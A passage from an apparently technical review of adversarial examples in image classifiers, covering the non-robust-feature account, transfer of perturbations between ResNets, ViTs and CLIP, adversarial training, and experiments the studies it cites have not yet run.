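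Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, explain this by proposing that many non-robust features respond to small parts of larger, meaningful patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Each pattern has many such parts, and different networks may learn different ones.

To test this, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on relabelled perturbations, as Ilyas and colleagues had, so that it would learn only non-robust features. They then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only the features that a robust network uses. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the classifier would have to guess and would be right about 10% of the time. It scored 21% to 23%. In a stricter version, in which any robust features the classifier had learned would count against it, accuracy was 11% to 14%. That is weak evidence, but accuracy in the strict version was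 22% to 24% on a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs, about twice the rate for guessing.

In a related test of which features networks share, Springer and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images using the features of different ResNet-50s and had a separately trained ordinary ResNet-50 classify them. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the features came from another ordinary network, 79.9% when they came from one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1/16, and 56.3% at a budget of 1. The slightly robust network's features were evidently the most useful to another network. Training for strong robustness seems to discard features that ordinary networks use, which would also explain why perturbations made on strongly robust surrogates transfer less well to ordinary victims.

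*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* extends the test to transformers. Springer and colleagues perturbed one photograph until its final features in a surrogate model, a ResNet-50, resembled those of another photograph. They then measured whether the two images' features also became similar in a different model, the victim. On ViT, the average cosine between the two sets of features was 0.07 with an ordinary surrogate and peaked at 0.21 with a slightly robust one. On CLIP, it rose from 0.53 to 0.61. The increases are more informative than the absolute values, because the paper's table has no figures for unperturbed images and two unrelated photographs may already have similar features in CLIP.

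These experiments support a narrower version of the feature account, in which a ResNet and a transformer share some patterns that an attack at 16/255 can change. They don't support the stronger idea that ordinary networks all learn the same non-robust features. Springer and colleagues conclude that even ordinary convolutional networks may have few features in common.

### Adversarial training as a remedy

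Adversarial training makes both convolutional networks and ViTs harder to attack, up to roughly the perturbation size used in training. In *Defense That Attacks*, after training at 2/255, the convolutional networks kept 27% to 41% accuracy under white-box, untargeted PGD at the same budget, and the ViTs kept 20% to 37%. DenseNet-201 and ViT-B/16 were almost equal, at 35.3% and 36.4%. When the attack budget was 5/255, their accuracy fell to 9.7% and 7.8%.

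Clean accuracy also fell substantially in both families. On the images used for the transfer tests, DenseNet-201 went from 74.8% to 64.1%, EfficientNetV2-L from 84.4% to 66.5% and ViT-B/16 from 83.8% to 68.2%. The average drop across the eight victims was 14 percentage points. Better training recipes reduce this drop. The four robust networks that Reznik and colleagues compared had clean accuracies of 71% to 80%, despite training at 4/255.

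A robust network also resists most perturbations made on ordinary networks, even at budgets well above its training budget. But an attacker can download a robust network and use it as the surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* therefore recommends testing both how well a defended model resists attacks and how well it serves as a surrogate.

With adversarial training, susceptibility fell sharply while transfer rose slightly, which also bears on the claim that the two have a common cause. At 4/255, Wang, Zheng and colleagues' white-box attack succeeded on every image on the ordinary ResNet-50, but its perturbations fooled ordinary networks of other architectures on only 2.8%. Between robust networks, the white-box rate averaged 30% and the transfer rate 5.8%. If one property of ordinary networks caused both susceptibility and transfer, weakening it should have reduced both. The result doesn't exclude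 a common cause, because adversarial training changes several properties at once.

### Missing experiments

The most important gap is that nobody in the studies above trained matched ResNets and ViTs on separate sets of photographs and then measured targeted transfer between them. Szegedy and colleagues tried a version of this in 2013, but with small networks and untargeted scoring. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) varies how much of the surrogate's training data overlaps with the victim's, to test the common assumption that more overlap makes attacks more successful, but it also uses an untargeted measure, the victim's loss of accuracy.

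Training networks on separate halves of ImageNet would test only whether transfer requires the same photographs. Both halves would contain the same kinds of patterns, so if Ilyas and colleagues are right, transfer would largely survive. Testing whether transfer depends on shared patterns would require two collections with the same classes but different sources, since pictures from different cameras and websites may not share the same faint regularities. If targeted transfer between networks of the same architecture then collapsed, the difference in data would be the likely cause, but if it survived, shared data could not be the whole explanation.

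Other gaps would be easier to fill. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one, but not two ordinary ResNet-50s with different starting weights. Without that baseline at 4/255, it is unclear how much of the weak transfer came from the difference in training and how much from the small perturbation budget. They also ran no targeted attacks from robust classifiers. None of these studies repeated Springer and colleagues' graded series of surrogates with transformers, and none varied data augmentation while holding the rest of the training fixed.
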